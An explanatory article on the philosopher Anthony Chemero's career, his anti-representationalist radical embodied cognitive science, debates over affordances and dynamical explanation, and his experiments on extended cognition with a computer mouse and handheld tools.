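# Anthony Chemero: career, radical embodied cognitive science and views on large language models

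## Who is Anthony Chemero, and how did he come to his subject?

Anthony Chemero is an American philosopher and cognitive scientist who argues that science can explain perception, thought and action without mental representations. A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something in the world, roughly as a map stands for a city. Most cognitive scientists assume that the mind works by building such states and operating on them. Chemero has spent three decades trying to explain the mind without them, an approach he calls radical embodied cognitive science (also the title of his 2009 book). He has done some of this work in the laboratory, which few philosophers do.

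Vanderbilt University's page *Anthony Chemero* lists him as Professor of Philosophy and Connected Computing. He moved there in 2026. Leiter Reports announced that April, in *Chemero from Cincinnati to Vanderbilt*, that he had accepted a senior offer from the philosophy department. He had taught at the University of Cincinnati since 2012, and its page *Tony Chemero* and the profile *Anthony Chemero* on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, are out of date and still place him there.

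The CV that Chemero updated in September 2025 is the best guide to his career before he moved to Cincinnati. Cincinnati's page lists him as a former professor of psychology at Franklin and Marshall College, but his CV lists his post there as part of a programme called Scientific and Philosophical Studies of Mind, and Vanderbilt also describes it that way.

### A sceptic before graduate school

As Guy Dove (2021) explains in *Embodied Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computational cognitive scientists treat thinking as a series of steps. The senses turn light or sound into symbols, the brain transforms the symbols according to rules, and the result is a sentence, a solved problem or a three-dimensional view of a room. This seemed necessary for vision, for example, because a small box nearby and a big box far away can cast the same patch of light on the retina.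 The light alone seems to leave the layout of the room open, so the brain has to use representations to infer the rest.

Embodied cognition is a loose family of objections and amendments to that picture. Its proponents hold that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as on the brain. As Dove notes, some would reformulate the computational account and others would reject it. Chemero would reject it, at least as an account of what minds generally do.

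His doubts started early. He earned a BA in philosophy in May 1991 at Tufts University, where his mentor was Daniel Dennett, one of the best-known philosophers of mind. Undergraduates did not usually have such access to eminent philosophers, but Tufts Now (2020), the university's news site, reported that Dennett had taught them throughout his career and enjoyed their questions. Dennett had earned his own doctorate at Oxford in the 1960s, with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle as his mentor, according to *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (Tufts Now, 2023).

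In "A Path to Ecological Psychology", a short essay for Zakaria Djebbara's collection *Affordances in Everyday Life* (2022), Chemero writes that he was already sceptical about mental representation when he started his doctorate. He attributes this to Dennett's influence and, even more, to reading Ryle.

He does not name an argument, but the likely one is in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where Ryle attacked the idea that a person who acts intelligently must first consult a rule or a plan in the head. Consulting a plan can itself be done intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act required consulting a plan first, that consultation would require another before it, and nobody would ever get started. Someone who accepts the same argument about representations is already most of the way to anti-representationalism.

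Dennett took a milder view, that crediting people with beliefs means taking a stance from which their behaviour becomes predictable, and that this does not require a separate sentence-like item in the head for each belief. In 2000 Chemero published an early defence of his own view, "Anti-representationalism and the Dynamical Stance", whose title seems to allude to his teacher's phrase "the intentional stance".

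### Robots without maps

Chemero went to Indiana University in 1992 and received his PhD in philosophy and cognitive science in May 1999. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, and Tim van Gelder directed his dissertation, *How to be an Anti-Representationalist*. Van Gelder was known for arguing that cognition may be less like running a program than like a physical process unfolding in continuous time. The committee also included the linguist Robert Port, who had argued for that view alongside van Gelder, and the logician J. Michael Dunn. Its other member, Ruth Garrett Millikan, held a view opposed to Chemero's and had built one of the most elaborate defences of mental representation at the time.

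But the work he remembers as "music to my young ears" was in robotics.

Conventional mobile robots of the time took a camera image, built an internal model of the room, and computed a plan from the model before moving. This was slow, and if somebody moved a chair after the robot took its picture, the whole plan could fail. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, dropped the central model. He built simple but complete robotic creatures, much like insects, and stacked their behaviours in layers. One layer steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a further one sent it towards distant places. Each layer ran more or less directly from sensors to motors, and higher layers could override lower ones. The University at Buffalo's *Brooks* (2003), a set of course notes, lists among the highlights of the theory the slogan of using the world as its own model, which means that the robot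 senses its surroundings again instead of relying on a stored model.

Randall Beer, then at Case Western Reserve University, started from the biology of insects. In 1988 Beer, Leon Sterling and colleagues described an artificial nervous system that made a simulated insect walk. Unlike most neural networks of the day, which consisted of identical units, it had different kinds of cells wired in different ways, as a real nervous system does. By changing the steady activity of a single cell, the researchers could make the insect walk at a range of speeds and with a range of gaits, all stable. The insect also adapted to disturbances. Beer and several engineers later tried a similar controller on a real six-legged robot.

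Beer and colleagues argued in 1990 that such a machine, as an autonomous agent, has to adapt from moment to moment without anyone telling it explicitly what to do in each situation. They thought that the classical approach in AI came largely from introspection, which is a poor guide to how a cockroach walks. *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (Beer, 1995) models agents more generally, treating the agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems, that is, two sets of equations in which the state of each affects how the other changes. The agent's actions alter its surroundings, which in turn alter its next actions through its senses. The behaviour is a product of both systems, so studying the agent alone will not explain it.

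It is unclear how much this proves about minds, since walking and dodging chairs are very different from planning a holiday. Defenders could reply that the approach was never only about movement: Beer (2000), in *Dynamical approaches to cognitive science*, reviewed work of the same kind on grammar and on a classic error that infants make when searching for hidden objects. Still, Brooks himself was less radical than his most famous title, "Intelligence without representation", suggests. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later protest that he had rejected AI's traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but had allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world".

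Chemero took from the two roboticists the claim that computing over representations gets in the way of building good mobile robots. Because this was a claim about engineering, he needed something more to extend it to people and animals.

### From Heidegger to Gibson

"Heidegger and Artificial Intelligence", a 1993 paper by the philosopher Beth Preston, convinced Chemero that Brooks's robots had something to do with German philosophy, though Brooks had insisted they did not.

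Martin Heidegger was a phenomenologist, a philosopher who studies experience as people live it. His best-known observation is about tools. A carpenter at work concentrates on the job and uses the hammer without first inspecting it and deducing what it is for. The carpenter notices the hammer as an object with properties only when the head works loose. If most of daily life is like this, then detached inspection of objects, which is how a model-building robot operates, is a special case and cannot be the foundation of everything else. After Heidegger, Chemero moved on to Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French phenomenologist who put the skilled, moving body at the centre of perception.

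He wondered how these two would have done cognitive science. In the 2022 essay, he writes that this question led him to James Gibson, the American psychologist who died in 1979, soon after publishing *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. He gave a slightly different account in *With the most profound misgivings* (2012), an interview with Dawid Lubiszewski and Witold Wachowski. There he recalled that he happened to be reading Gibson and Merleau-Ponty at the same time in graduate school and was struck by the similarities. Either way, he decided that Gibson had sketched the psychology that phenomenologists ought to be doing.

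Gibson's followers, called ecological psychologists, deny that the problem of the two boxes is real. They argue that it arises only for a fixed eye that receives a single snapshot. As animals move, the light reaching them changes, and near things sweep past faster than far ones. Gibson held that this changing pattern contains enough information to tell near from far, so the brain does not need to supply any that is missing. In Chemero's summary, perception is the use of information in the environment to guide behaviour, with no representations in between.

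And what animals perceive, on this account, is above all affordances. An affordance is an opportunity for action that the environment offers an animal: an apple affords eating, and a step affords climbing to an animal with long enough legs. Chemero likes examples in which the opportunities keep shifting. A man walking home in the rain crosses a wet pavement, then wet wooden stairs, then a dry porch. Indoors he takes off his shoes and walks in socks on carpet and then on a wood floor. Each surface affords walking in a slightly different way, and he adjusts without a thought. (What exactly an affordance is, ecological psychologists dispute, and Chemero is a party to the quarrel.)

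Gibson's ideas appealed to Chemero, who was writing a dissertation against representation. Chemero told Lubiszewski and Wachowski that when people talk of representation, they normally assume an organism that faces an independent, structured world and has internal structures that stand in for external ones. An opponent can deny that the organism has such internal structures, or that what it perceives is fully independent of it. Chemero read Gibson as denying both. He also noticed that Gibson's ideas, unlike Heidegger's and Merleau-Ponty's, had already led to many scientific discoveries.

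Some evidence suggests that Chemero did not entirely invent the kinship between Gibson and Merleau-Ponty. The archives at Cornell hold detailed notes that Gibson took on Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* while writing his last book. Chemero counts this as partial confirmation, which seems about right, since the notes show that Gibson read Merleau-Ponty closely but not how much he agreed with.

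### Edward Reed's course

Chemero finished his doctorate as a philosopher who had read Gibson and liked him. By his own account, he became serious about ecological psychology because of a job. Franklin and Marshall College, in Pennsylvania, hired him to replace Edward Reed, an ecological psychologist who had died young. Reed had helped to write the main reply to Gibson's critics in 1981 and had taught a course called "Ecological Psychology". Chemero promised at his interview that he could teach it, and he spent the six months between the offer and the start of the job learning enough to do so. He writes that he "fell in intellectual love" while reading Reed and Gibson.

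Chemero's own account of his career fits his CV rather well. He gave two talks to the college's psychology colloquium in March 1999, one of them called "Anti-Representationalism", and a spring offer with an autumn start would have left about six months before he started. Most of his titles up to then concern representation, neural networks and evolution. In 2000 he published in *Ecological Psychology* for the first time, and he had three more articles there by the end of 2003. That year he also took up a research post at the University of Connecticut's Center for the Ecological Study of Perception and Action. More recently he has been under contract to co-edit a volume of Reed's selected writings.

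Chemero continued to work with robots at the college. In February 2000 he lectured there on how to teach cognitive science with Lego robots, and from 2001 he had $54,000 from the National Science Foundation to build an AI lab for undergraduates. His students evolved controllers for robots and for a simulated insect, projects similar to Brooks's and Beer's work.

Chemero also remained a philosopher. He writes that he wanted to clarify the concepts of ecological psychology as an outsider, as Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of mental representation, had tried to do for cognitive psychology. He adds that neither of them succeeded.

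Chemero started at Franklin and Marshall as a visiting assistant professor. He got a regular assistant professorship in 2001, chaired his programme from 2004 to 2006 and became an associate professor in 2006. In 2012 he moved to the University of Cincinnati as a professor in the philosophy and psychology departments, though he also lists a professorship at Franklin and Marshall for that first year. Cincinnati made him a Distinguished Research Professor in 2019.

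In his new post at Cincinnati, he could supervise doctoral students, which he could not do at a liberal arts college. He directed or co-directed thirteen dissertations there between 2015 and 2025, most in philosophy and a few in psychology, and many of those students became his co-authors.

His description of his field has also changed. In 2012 he listed his specialisms as the philosophy of cognitive science and the philosophy of science. By 2025 he had expanded the first to "Philosophy of Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence", and a year later Vanderbilt added computing to his title.

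## What is radical embodied cognitive science, and what do its critics say?

Chemero set out his theory in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009), which was shortlisted for the Lakatos Award, a prize for books in the philosophy of science. He told Lubiszewski and Wachowski that he stole the name from the philosopher Andy Clark, who had used it for a position he thought too extreme. The theory is "radical" because it rejects mental representations, which many other embodied cognition researchers accept.

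His main opponent in the book is Jerry Fodor. In the preface, Chemero calls Fodor his "favorite philosopher" and says he thinks Fodor is "wrong about nearly everything." In the first chapter, he complains about arguments, made before much evidence is in, that a rival research programme cannot work. He compares Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky to Hegel and then, because he thought it would be fun, to intelligent design theorists. When Chemero sent him a copy, Fodor replied kindly that he looked forward to reading it "with the most profound misgivings", and Chemero hung the letter on his office wall.

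### The dynamical stance

Much of the book's case against representation goes back to Chemero's *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance* (2000). He argued that anti-representationalists had conflated the claim that minds contain no representations with the claim that scientists can explain what minds do without mentioning representations. His own position is roughly to accept the second claim and reject the first.

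His main example comes from Tim van Gelder, who co-directed his dissertation. A steam engine has to run at a steady speed although its load and steam pressure keep changing. An engineer could solve this computationally by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. James Watt's governor keeps the speed steady without going through these steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve a little. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

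Van Gelder described the arms with an equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. The first term on the right flings the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third damps their swing. If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns steadily once a second, they settle at about 60 degrees. If the spindle slows by a tenth, they sink to about 52 degrees.

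The engine's speed has its own equation, which includes the arm angle because the arms control the valve. So each quantity continuously changes the other. Anyone with both equations can predict what the governor will do, even under a load nobody has tried, and nothing in the calculation corresponds to measuring a speed or comparing it with a target.

Van Gelder thought that the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the engine's speed. The philosopher William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that advocates of dynamical models are wrong to claim they can do without internal representations. Chemero agrees with Bechtel about the governor. He uses a definition close to that of Ruth Millikan, the defender of representation on his dissertation committee. On this definition, one part of a system produces a representation, another part consumes it,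 and the representation's function is to fit the consumer's behaviour to some condition in the world. The spindle, arms and valve meet that definition, and if even a steam engine contains representations, it is hopeless to deny that brains do.

But he thinks the second claim still holds. An observer has to understand how the governor works before identifying the arm angle as a representation, and once the equations are available, calling the angle a representation adds no new predictions. Chemero calls explaining the system with the equations alone taking the "dynamical stance".

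He makes the same argument about robots that researchers at the University of Sussex evolved in the 1990s. They selected controllers only for success at a task, such as tracking a target. One controller was a small network with feedback. The researchers described the robot's surroundings with two numbers, its distance from the centre of the space and the angle it had to turn to face the centre. When they coupled the network's equations to that description, the target was a point attractor, a state that the whole system moves towards from wherever it starts. One can call the activity between the robot's visual inputs and its motors a representation only after doing this analysis, which already predicts what the robot will do.

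Part of this dispute may be a matter of definition. The book's third chapter surveys philosophical theories of representation, and a review titled *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* praised it as one of the clearest accounts of the subject. But the psychologist Andrew Wilson, who broadly shares Chemero's outlook and wrote a series of blog posts about the book, worried in *Chemero 2009 chapter 4 dynamical stance* (2011) that the definition was so broad that it was starting to lose its explanatory value. He also disliked "stances", and wanted reasons other than convenience to reject representations. A definition that covers a pair of swinging arms does seem to make representations both easy to find and easy to do without, and most defenders of mental representation have something richer in mind.

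One of Wilson's readers offered a good counterexample. A scanner sends a page to a printer, which prints a copy ten seconds later. Equations relating the copy to the original could predict every smudge, but whoever wrote them would have missed the image file in between. Chemero can answer this because he sets two conditions on the stance. There must be a large class of dynamical models that need no representational gloss, and the best explanations of cognition must be among them. The scanner fails the second condition. This is a fair reply, but it means the governor and robot examples cannot settle anything about human thought, and psychologists still have to find out whether people are more like the governor or the scanner.

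### Does a dynamical model explain anything?

Chemero himself raised a further difficulty, using an example from physics. Around 1900, Ernst Mach wanted physicists to describe what they could observe and leave out atoms, which nobody had seen. Mach lost the argument, largely because atomic theory helped physicists decide what to look for next. Representations might be useful in the same way. If believing in them leads to good experiments, and dynamical models only summarise results afterwards, psychologists should keep representations even if those models fit the data.

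His reply in the book rests mostly on a model of finger movements by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz. People can wag their two index fingers in mirror image or in parallel. If they start in parallel and speed up, at some point they switch to the mirror pattern without meaning to. In the model, φ is the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

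The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Both patterns are stable while the ratio is above one quarter, but only the mirror pattern is stable below it, so a person who started in parallel has to switch. Researchers can also use a dynamical model to decide what to test. This one predicts that the parallel pattern will become more erratic just before the switch, and experimenters later confirmed it.

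Wilson thought this an odd example because Kelso had described his own approach as phenomenological (in Mach's sense of sticking to what can be observed) and because, in Wilson's view, later discoveries mostly counted against it. In 2012 Chemero himself told Lubiszewski and Wachowski that he had relied too much on the model, which was useful and familiar but "hardly the state of the art". He also said he had underestimated how many people, including Bechtel, believe that dynamical models describe behaviour without explaining it. By then he was working on a new theory of dynamical explanation with the philosopher Michael Silberstein.

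The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2011) argued that some dynamical accounts are real explanations because they describe mechanisms, meaning parts whose organised activity produces the behaviour. But he added that such explanations may allow researchers to look for representations among the parts, so this middle position may be less comfortable for Chemero than outright rejection. *Naturalizing Normativity*, a doctoral project on Chemero's method, argues more broadly that dynamical equations can fit almost anything, so Chemero needs Gibson's psychology to restrict them. Even then, it argues, the result will at best be a set of disconnected models of surface phenomena.

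### Affordances as relations

Chemero also needs Gibson to account for meaning. If the brain does not add meaning to what the senses deliver, the meaning has to be in what the animal perceives. Gibson's followers hold that affordances supply it, which raises the question of where exactly an affordance is.

Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace gave the standard answer in 1981, in their reply to Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They treated affordances as dispositions of things in the environment. Salt is disposed to dissolve, but this shows only when there is water. Similarly, a step is disposed to be climbed, but this shows only when there is an animal with the matching capacity, which they called an effectivity.

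Chemero rejected this in articles from 2001 and 2003 and developed his alternative in the 2009 book. Dispositions, he argued, cannot fail: put salt in water under the right conditions and it dissolves. Abilities can. A person who is perfectly able to climb stairs sometimes trips, so an ability must be something other than a disposition. He also thought that perceiving an affordance is less like noticing that a car has a dent, which is a property of the car, than like noticing that it is raining, which is a feature of a whole situation. He wrote the result as a relation:

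Affords-φ(feature, ability)

where φ is now a behaviour such as climbing. "Taller than" is a fact about two people together and belongs to neither of them alone. In the same way, "affords climbing" holds between a feature of a situation and an animal's ability.

William Warren's 1984 stair-climbing study shows how this works. Warren asked short and tall men which steps they could climb without using their hands. The tall men said yes to higher steps, but both groups switched from yes to no at the same ratio of step height to leg length, about 0.88. The limit is therefore 66 cm for someone with 75 cm legs and about 79 cm for someone with 90 cm legs, so a 70 cm step affords climbing to the second person but not to the first. Leg length is only a convenient proxy for ability, which is the term in Chemero's formula. A bad knee reduces someone's ability to climb without changing the length of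 their legs.

Wilson defended the older view in *Chemero 2009 chapter 7 affordances etc* (2011). He argued that when a complex disposition seems to fail, its conditions have not been met. For example, someone sitting in a chair is not a walking device at that moment, and has to become one before the floor can support a walk. He also thought that Chemero had confused the world with information about the world. Two people see a step from different places, so their perceiving is relational, but they perceive the same step.

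Another dispute concerned what happens to affordances when no animal is around. Chemero borrowed Dennett's distinction between being lovely, which a valley can be even if nobody has seen it, and being a suspect, which requires that somebody actually suspects you. He argued that affordances are like loveliness because they require animals with the right abilities to exist, but not to be present. Wilson replied that the dispositional view can also account for this, since the physical properties that underlie a disposition persist whether or not an animal is there. Neither side seems to have much advantage on this point.

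Chemero admits that the two views predict the same experimental results. Warren would have found the same 0.88 whether climbability is a property of the step or a relation between the step and the climber. The choice depends on which view fits better with a person's other beliefs. In his 2022 essay, Chemero attributes his own preference to having come to Gibson through phenomenology and robots.

Chemero worked with Turvey despite their disagreement. He admits that his definitions are circular, because affordances and abilities make sense only in terms of each other. In *Complexity, Hypersets, and the Ecological Perspective on Perception-Action*, Chemero and Turvey (2007) used hypersets to defend such self-referring definitions as part of the ecological approach. Hypersets are sets that may contain themselves, directly or through their members, which ordinary set theory forbids. They give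 a consistent mathematics for things that can only be defined together. In "Gibsonian Affordances for Roboticists", published the same year, Chemero and Turvey used hypersets to compare their own accounts of affordances with a third, which treated affordances as representations inside the robot. They concluded that both of their accounts were compatible with direct perception and that the third was not.

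### One environment or two?

Edward Baggs and Chemero later found a use for both views of affordances. Their paper *Radical embodiment in two directions* (2021) aimed to unite ecological psychology with enactivism, a school which holds that living things bring forth their own meaningful worlds through their activity. The two schools seem to disagree about whether the environment exists before the animal. Baggs and Chemero replied that the schools mean different things by "environment". One is the habitat, a set of resources "for a typical, or ideal, member of a species", as quoted in *Bringing Forth Within* (2020), a paper that builds on their proposal. The other is the umwelt, the surroundings as they are meaningful to a particular individual.

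A public staircase is part of the human habitat and can be called climbable even when the building is empty, which fits Turvey's account of affordances as dispositions. For a toddler or an adult on crutches, the same staircase belongs to a different umwelt, and Chemero's account of affordances as relations works better. Ecological psychologists can start from the habitat and ask how it constrains what individuals do, while enactivists start from an individual and ask how the world comes to appear to it as it does.

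Tom Ziemke had already praised the 2009 book for bringing the two schools together against a more watered-down form of embodied cognition. In his review *Realism Redux* (2011), he called Chemero's version of Gibson more coherent than the original. But he doubted that Chemero's realism would entirely convince constructivists, who hold that knowers construct the world they know. The concept of the habitat is partly a response to such readers, but it does not fully concede their view, because it retains an environment that exists before any particular perceiver.

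Baggs and Chemero borrowed the word "umwelt" from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, but the philosopher Tim Elmo Feiten objected that they were not using it in Uexküll's sense. Chemero concedes that Feiten is probably right. He reassessed the concept with Feiten and Kristopher Holland in *Worlds Apart* (2020). He has also warned that the "typical member" of a species must mean a statistical average, because treating it as the normal member would be a step towards ableism.

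### Information without guarantees

Chemero's dispute with other Gibsonians about information matters more for his theory of thought. Turvey and his colleagues took Gibson's idea of information in light to require a one-to-one correspondence, meaning that a pattern in the light carries information about something only if the pattern never occurs without that thing. Rob Withagen and Chemero argued in 2009 that this requirement is far too strict.

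Suppose someone sees a light on in a colleague's office and goes up to talk to her. She is usually there when the light is on, but occasionally she has gone home and forgotten to turn it off. On the strict view, the light never carries information about her, even when she is in. Chemero finds this hard to accept because people guide their behaviour by such patterns all the time. He and Withagen also argued from evolution that a cue can help an animal survive without being perfectly reliable.

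Many ecological psychologists think that this abandons Gibson. Their worry is reasonable, because the guarantee made inference unnecessary. If the pattern cannot occur without the thing, the animal has nothing left to work out. But if the colleague is in only nine times out of ten when the light is on, a critic can say that the visitor must judge how likely the colleague is to be in, which looks like the mental work that Gibson wanted to avoid. Chemero answers that the visitor simply responds to the light and is sometimes wrong. This describes a habit rather well, but it is less convincing when the visitor remembers that it is a public holiday and stays at home.

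### Thinking about what is not there

The hardest objection concerns things that the environment does not currently supply. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made it in "Doing without Representing?" (1994), where they called some problems "representation-hungry". These include reasoning about what is absent, imaginary or merely possible, and responding to things that have no common physical appearance. For example, a person can pick out everything valuable in a house, even though a pearl, a signed first edition and an old share certificate share no pattern of light.

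Most people use "mental representation" to mean an inner state that guides behaviour in place of something absent and that can be wrong about it. For example, someone in Cairo might pack a thick coat for a trip to Oslo next week, but not for a trip to Lagos. The packing depends on the weather in Oslo, yet next week's weather has not happened, so nobody can see it. Something present now has to guide the packing instead, and it must be something that can be wrong, because Oslo may turn out to be warm.

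Chemero's favourite examples do not explain how people think about absent things. The governor works because it is always attached to the engine, and it stops regulating if the spindle is disconnected. The Sussex robot tracks a target that is in front of it. In each case the modeller couples two systems, but when a person in Cairo thinks about Oslo, it is unclear what the second system would be.

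Chemero gave one reply with Jelle Bruineberg and Erik Rietveld in "General Ecological Information Supports Engagement with Affordances for 'Higher' Cognition" (2019), which builds on his looser notion of information. On this notion, a pattern need only be regularly connected with what it is about, so something present can connect an animal with something absent. An insect can follow a pheromone to food that it cannot yet sense, and a person who sees a refrigerator can act on the beer inside. Human customs create many more regularities of this kind. Chemero and his co-authors also apply the idea to architects who let the future behaviour of visitors guide the design of an exhibition. The visitors are absent, but the architects have years of practice and are surrounded by drawings, models and colleagues.

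This explains much of the coat example. The ticket, the calendar and the forecast are all in Cairo, and a seasoned traveller may respond to them with little deliberation. It explains less when there is no suitable cue or when the thought is new. For example, a mathematician lying awake in the dark may discover a mistake in a proof about prime numbers. Years of training with pencil and paper explain how she became able to do this, but the training is over, and she now relies on whatever it left in her. A defender of representation will say that the word "representation" was meant to describe what the training left in her.

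The second reply, "Radical Embodied Cognitive Science and 'Real Cognition'" (2021), which Chemero wrote with Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira and Vicente Raja, addresses such cases directly. They offer an account of explicit thinking, including remembering, planning and imagining what might have happened. They start from a pragmatist view of science, on which scientists value models as tools for what they can do with them, and a model need not be a picture of its target. If scientists can think about distant stars by using models that represent nothing, perhaps people in general can think about absent things without inner pictures of them. Chemero and his coauthors then fill in this sketch with ideas from ecological psychology and nonlinear dynamics.

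Chemero's reply depends on why the tool works, which philosophers of science have not settled. Suppose an engineer tests a scale model of a bridge in a wind tunnel and learns something about the real bridge. A natural explanation is that the model resembles the bridge in the ways that matter and the engineer uses it in the bridge's place, but this seems to treat the model as a representation. A pragmatist can answer that "resembles in the ways that matter" is just a way of praising tools that turned out to be useful.

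Both replies succeed against the charge that the theory offers no account of absent things. But they are mainly conceptual, and the dynamical stance requires more. By Chemero's own standard, a scientist may leave out representations once a dynamical model predicts the behaviour at least as well without them, as one does for the governor and the fingers. Neither paper supplies such a model for packing a coat or checking a proof.

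Chemero can fall back on pluralism. At the end of his 2009 book he writes that he has not shown his approach to be "the one true story about the mind", and he told Lubiszewski and Wachowski that no single theory will explain perception, action, reasoning, social life and creativity. He could therefore let Fodor's successors explain some abstract reasoning, though his later papers suggest that he would rather not.

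## What did he test in the laboratory, and where did it lead?

Chemero argues that the mind does not work by operating on internal representations of the world. If he is right, there is less reason to think that the mind is confined to the body. According to the hypothesis of extended cognition, a cognitive system can include tools and other things outside the body. Philosophers had debated this hypothesis mostly with thought experiments, but in 2010 Chemero, Dobromir Dotov and Lin Nie tried to test it with a computer mouse.

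### The mouse experiment

The laboratory work started from Heidegger's carpenter, who notices the hammer only when something goes wrong with it. In *Dynamics, Data, and Noise in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chemero explains Heidegger's three terms with a bicycle. It is "ready-to-hand" while the cyclist thinks only about the traffic and the way home, "unready-to-hand" when the gears slip but she can still ride, and "present-at-hand" when a flat tyre stops her.

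On the extended view, the working bicycle is part of the system that gets her home. When it malfunctions, it stops being part of that system and becomes a problem for the system to solve. In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) looked for this change in people's movements and attention.

Six students at the University of Connecticut each played a one-minute video game six times. They used a mouse to move a pointer, and a dot on the screen moved away from it. They had to herd the dot into a grey circle while counting backwards by threes out loud. The dot never settled, so they had to keep correcting, as if balancing a pole on a fingertip. About halfway through each game, the pointer jumped around at random near its proper position for three seconds, and then the mouse worked normally again.

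A motion tracker followed a marker on the player's finger. The researchers analysed only the hand's side-to-side acceleration. Chemero says they "cared about the noise, not the data", and they were not interested in where the hand went or how well anyone played.

They wanted to find a pattern in this noise called 1/f scaling, or pink noise. In white noise, each fluctuation is independent of the last, as with rolls of a die. In brown noise, each value is the previous one plus a random step. Pink noise lies halfway between the two, and its fluctuations are correlated over both short and long stretches of time.

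To measure it, the researchers added up the accelerations to form a running total, cut this into windows of equal length and fitted a straight line in each. They calculated how far the total typically strayed from the lines, and then did the same with longer windows. If n is the length of the window and F(n) the typical distance from the line, the relation is

F(n) ∝ n^α

An exponent α of about 0.5 indicates white noise, 1 pink noise and 1.5 brown noise. Making the window four times as long doubles the typical distance for white noise and quadruples it for pink noise.

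The psychologist Guy Van Orden and his colleagues had argued that pink noise, or 1/f scaling, is a signature of what complexity researchers call interaction-dominant systems. In these systems, the parts affect one another so strongly that a disturbance in one spreads through the rest and comes back to it. Chemero contrasts them with a computer-controlled welding arm, where a little noise in the commands may put one weld a few millimetres out but doesn't affect the next. If Van Orden and his colleagues were right, finding pink noise where the hand meets the mouse would suggest that the person and the mouse form a single system.

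While the mouse worked, the exponent was clearly above the level of white noise. It fell during the disturbance and recovered afterwards. The researchers had hoped it would drop all the way to white noise, but it stayed just above that level. They argued that this fits Heidegger's account, since an unready-to-hand tool is still in use. They had also kept the disturbance mild so that players could stay in control.

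Dotov and colleagues ran a second experiment at Franklin and Marshall to test attention. The disturbance now lasted six seconds. Nine people produced usable results, while two others let the dot escape and two forgot to start counting again. Counting almost stopped during the disturbance, then returned to its earlier rate. This fits Heidegger's description, but it would also fit many others. A driver stops talking when another car swerves in front of her, but that doesn't show that the other car had been part of her mind.

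The researchers concluded that they had demonstrated Heidegger's transition and found evidence for extended cognition. Chemero adds that several attempts failed before they learned about this way of analysing noise and designed the game around it. He sees this as another reply to the worry that dynamical models only summarise results, because here the researchers got the idea for the experiment from the model.

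### Can 1/f scaling show that a mind extends?

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Simon Farrell and Roger Ratcliff had shown in 2005 that simulated systems without strong interactions between their parts can produce 1/f noise. In *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011) conceded that 1/f noise is not sufficient evidence of an interaction-dominant system. They reanalyzed the six students' data for multifractality, which they considered a better sign. A signal is multifractal if its small and large fluctuations scale differently, so that no single exponent describes it.

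They found a range of exponents, as they had hoped. The spread averaged 0.236 before the disturbance, 0.202 in the section containing it and 0.199 afterwards. They had predicted the drop but not that it would last, and suggested that the two tasks together had been taxing. The lasting drop is awkward for their interpretation because, by the older measure, the mouse rejoined the system within seconds, while by the one they now preferred, the system had still not recovered even though the mouse was working perfectly. They found no effect of trial number, which is evidence against fatigue or learning across trials. But every recorded trial included a disturbance, so they would have seen much the same results if the spread narrowed over the course of a minute regardless of the disturbance.

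In his later chapter, Chemero is more confident that 1/f noise is evidence of interaction dominance. He admits that the inference is not foolproof, but calls the simulated counterexamples gerrymandered because no principle of physiology or psychology led anyone to build them. Since he sees no other plausible explanation of why 1/f noise is so common in human behaviour, he calls his argument an "inference to the only explanation". It is reasonable to ask his critics for a plausible alternative, but his claim is stronger than the one he and his co-authors made in 2011.

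The drop may also have a simpler explanation. During the disturbance the computer moved the pointer at random, and a player reacting to random jumps will probably make more random movements. That would make the noise whiter even if the mouse had never been part of the player's mind. A useful comparison would be an equally difficult but regular disturbance, such as swapping the pointer's left and right movements.

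*Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems* (Favela, Amon and colleagues, 2021), which Chemero co-wrote, reports an experiment on a larger group with different tools. Blindfolded students stood in front of a doorway with sliding panels, set between 40 and 75 cm apart, and judged whether they could walk through without turning their shoulders. They explored the gap with a wooden rod or an Enactive Torch, a handheld device that measures distance by infrared and makes a wrist strap vibrate more strongly when a surface is near. An earlier analysis of the same experiment had found that the students judged about as accurately with these tools as with their eyes, though they felt less sure.

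Nineteen of the 27 students provided usable movement data. The average exponent was 1.29 with the rod and 1.27 with the torch, and it did not depend reliably on the tool, the width of the gap or practice. Favela and colleagues took this as support for the claim that a person with a tool can be an extended cognitive system. But these exponents are about halfway between pink and brown noise, and the experiment included no disturbance and no empty-handed condition for comparison. If empty hands move the same way, the pattern may have more to do with arms than with tools.

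The paper acknowledges that there was no known replication of any direct experiment on extended cognition, including the one with the mouse. It also leaves open whether a more conventional theory, in which the brain represents the tool as part of the body, could explain the results.

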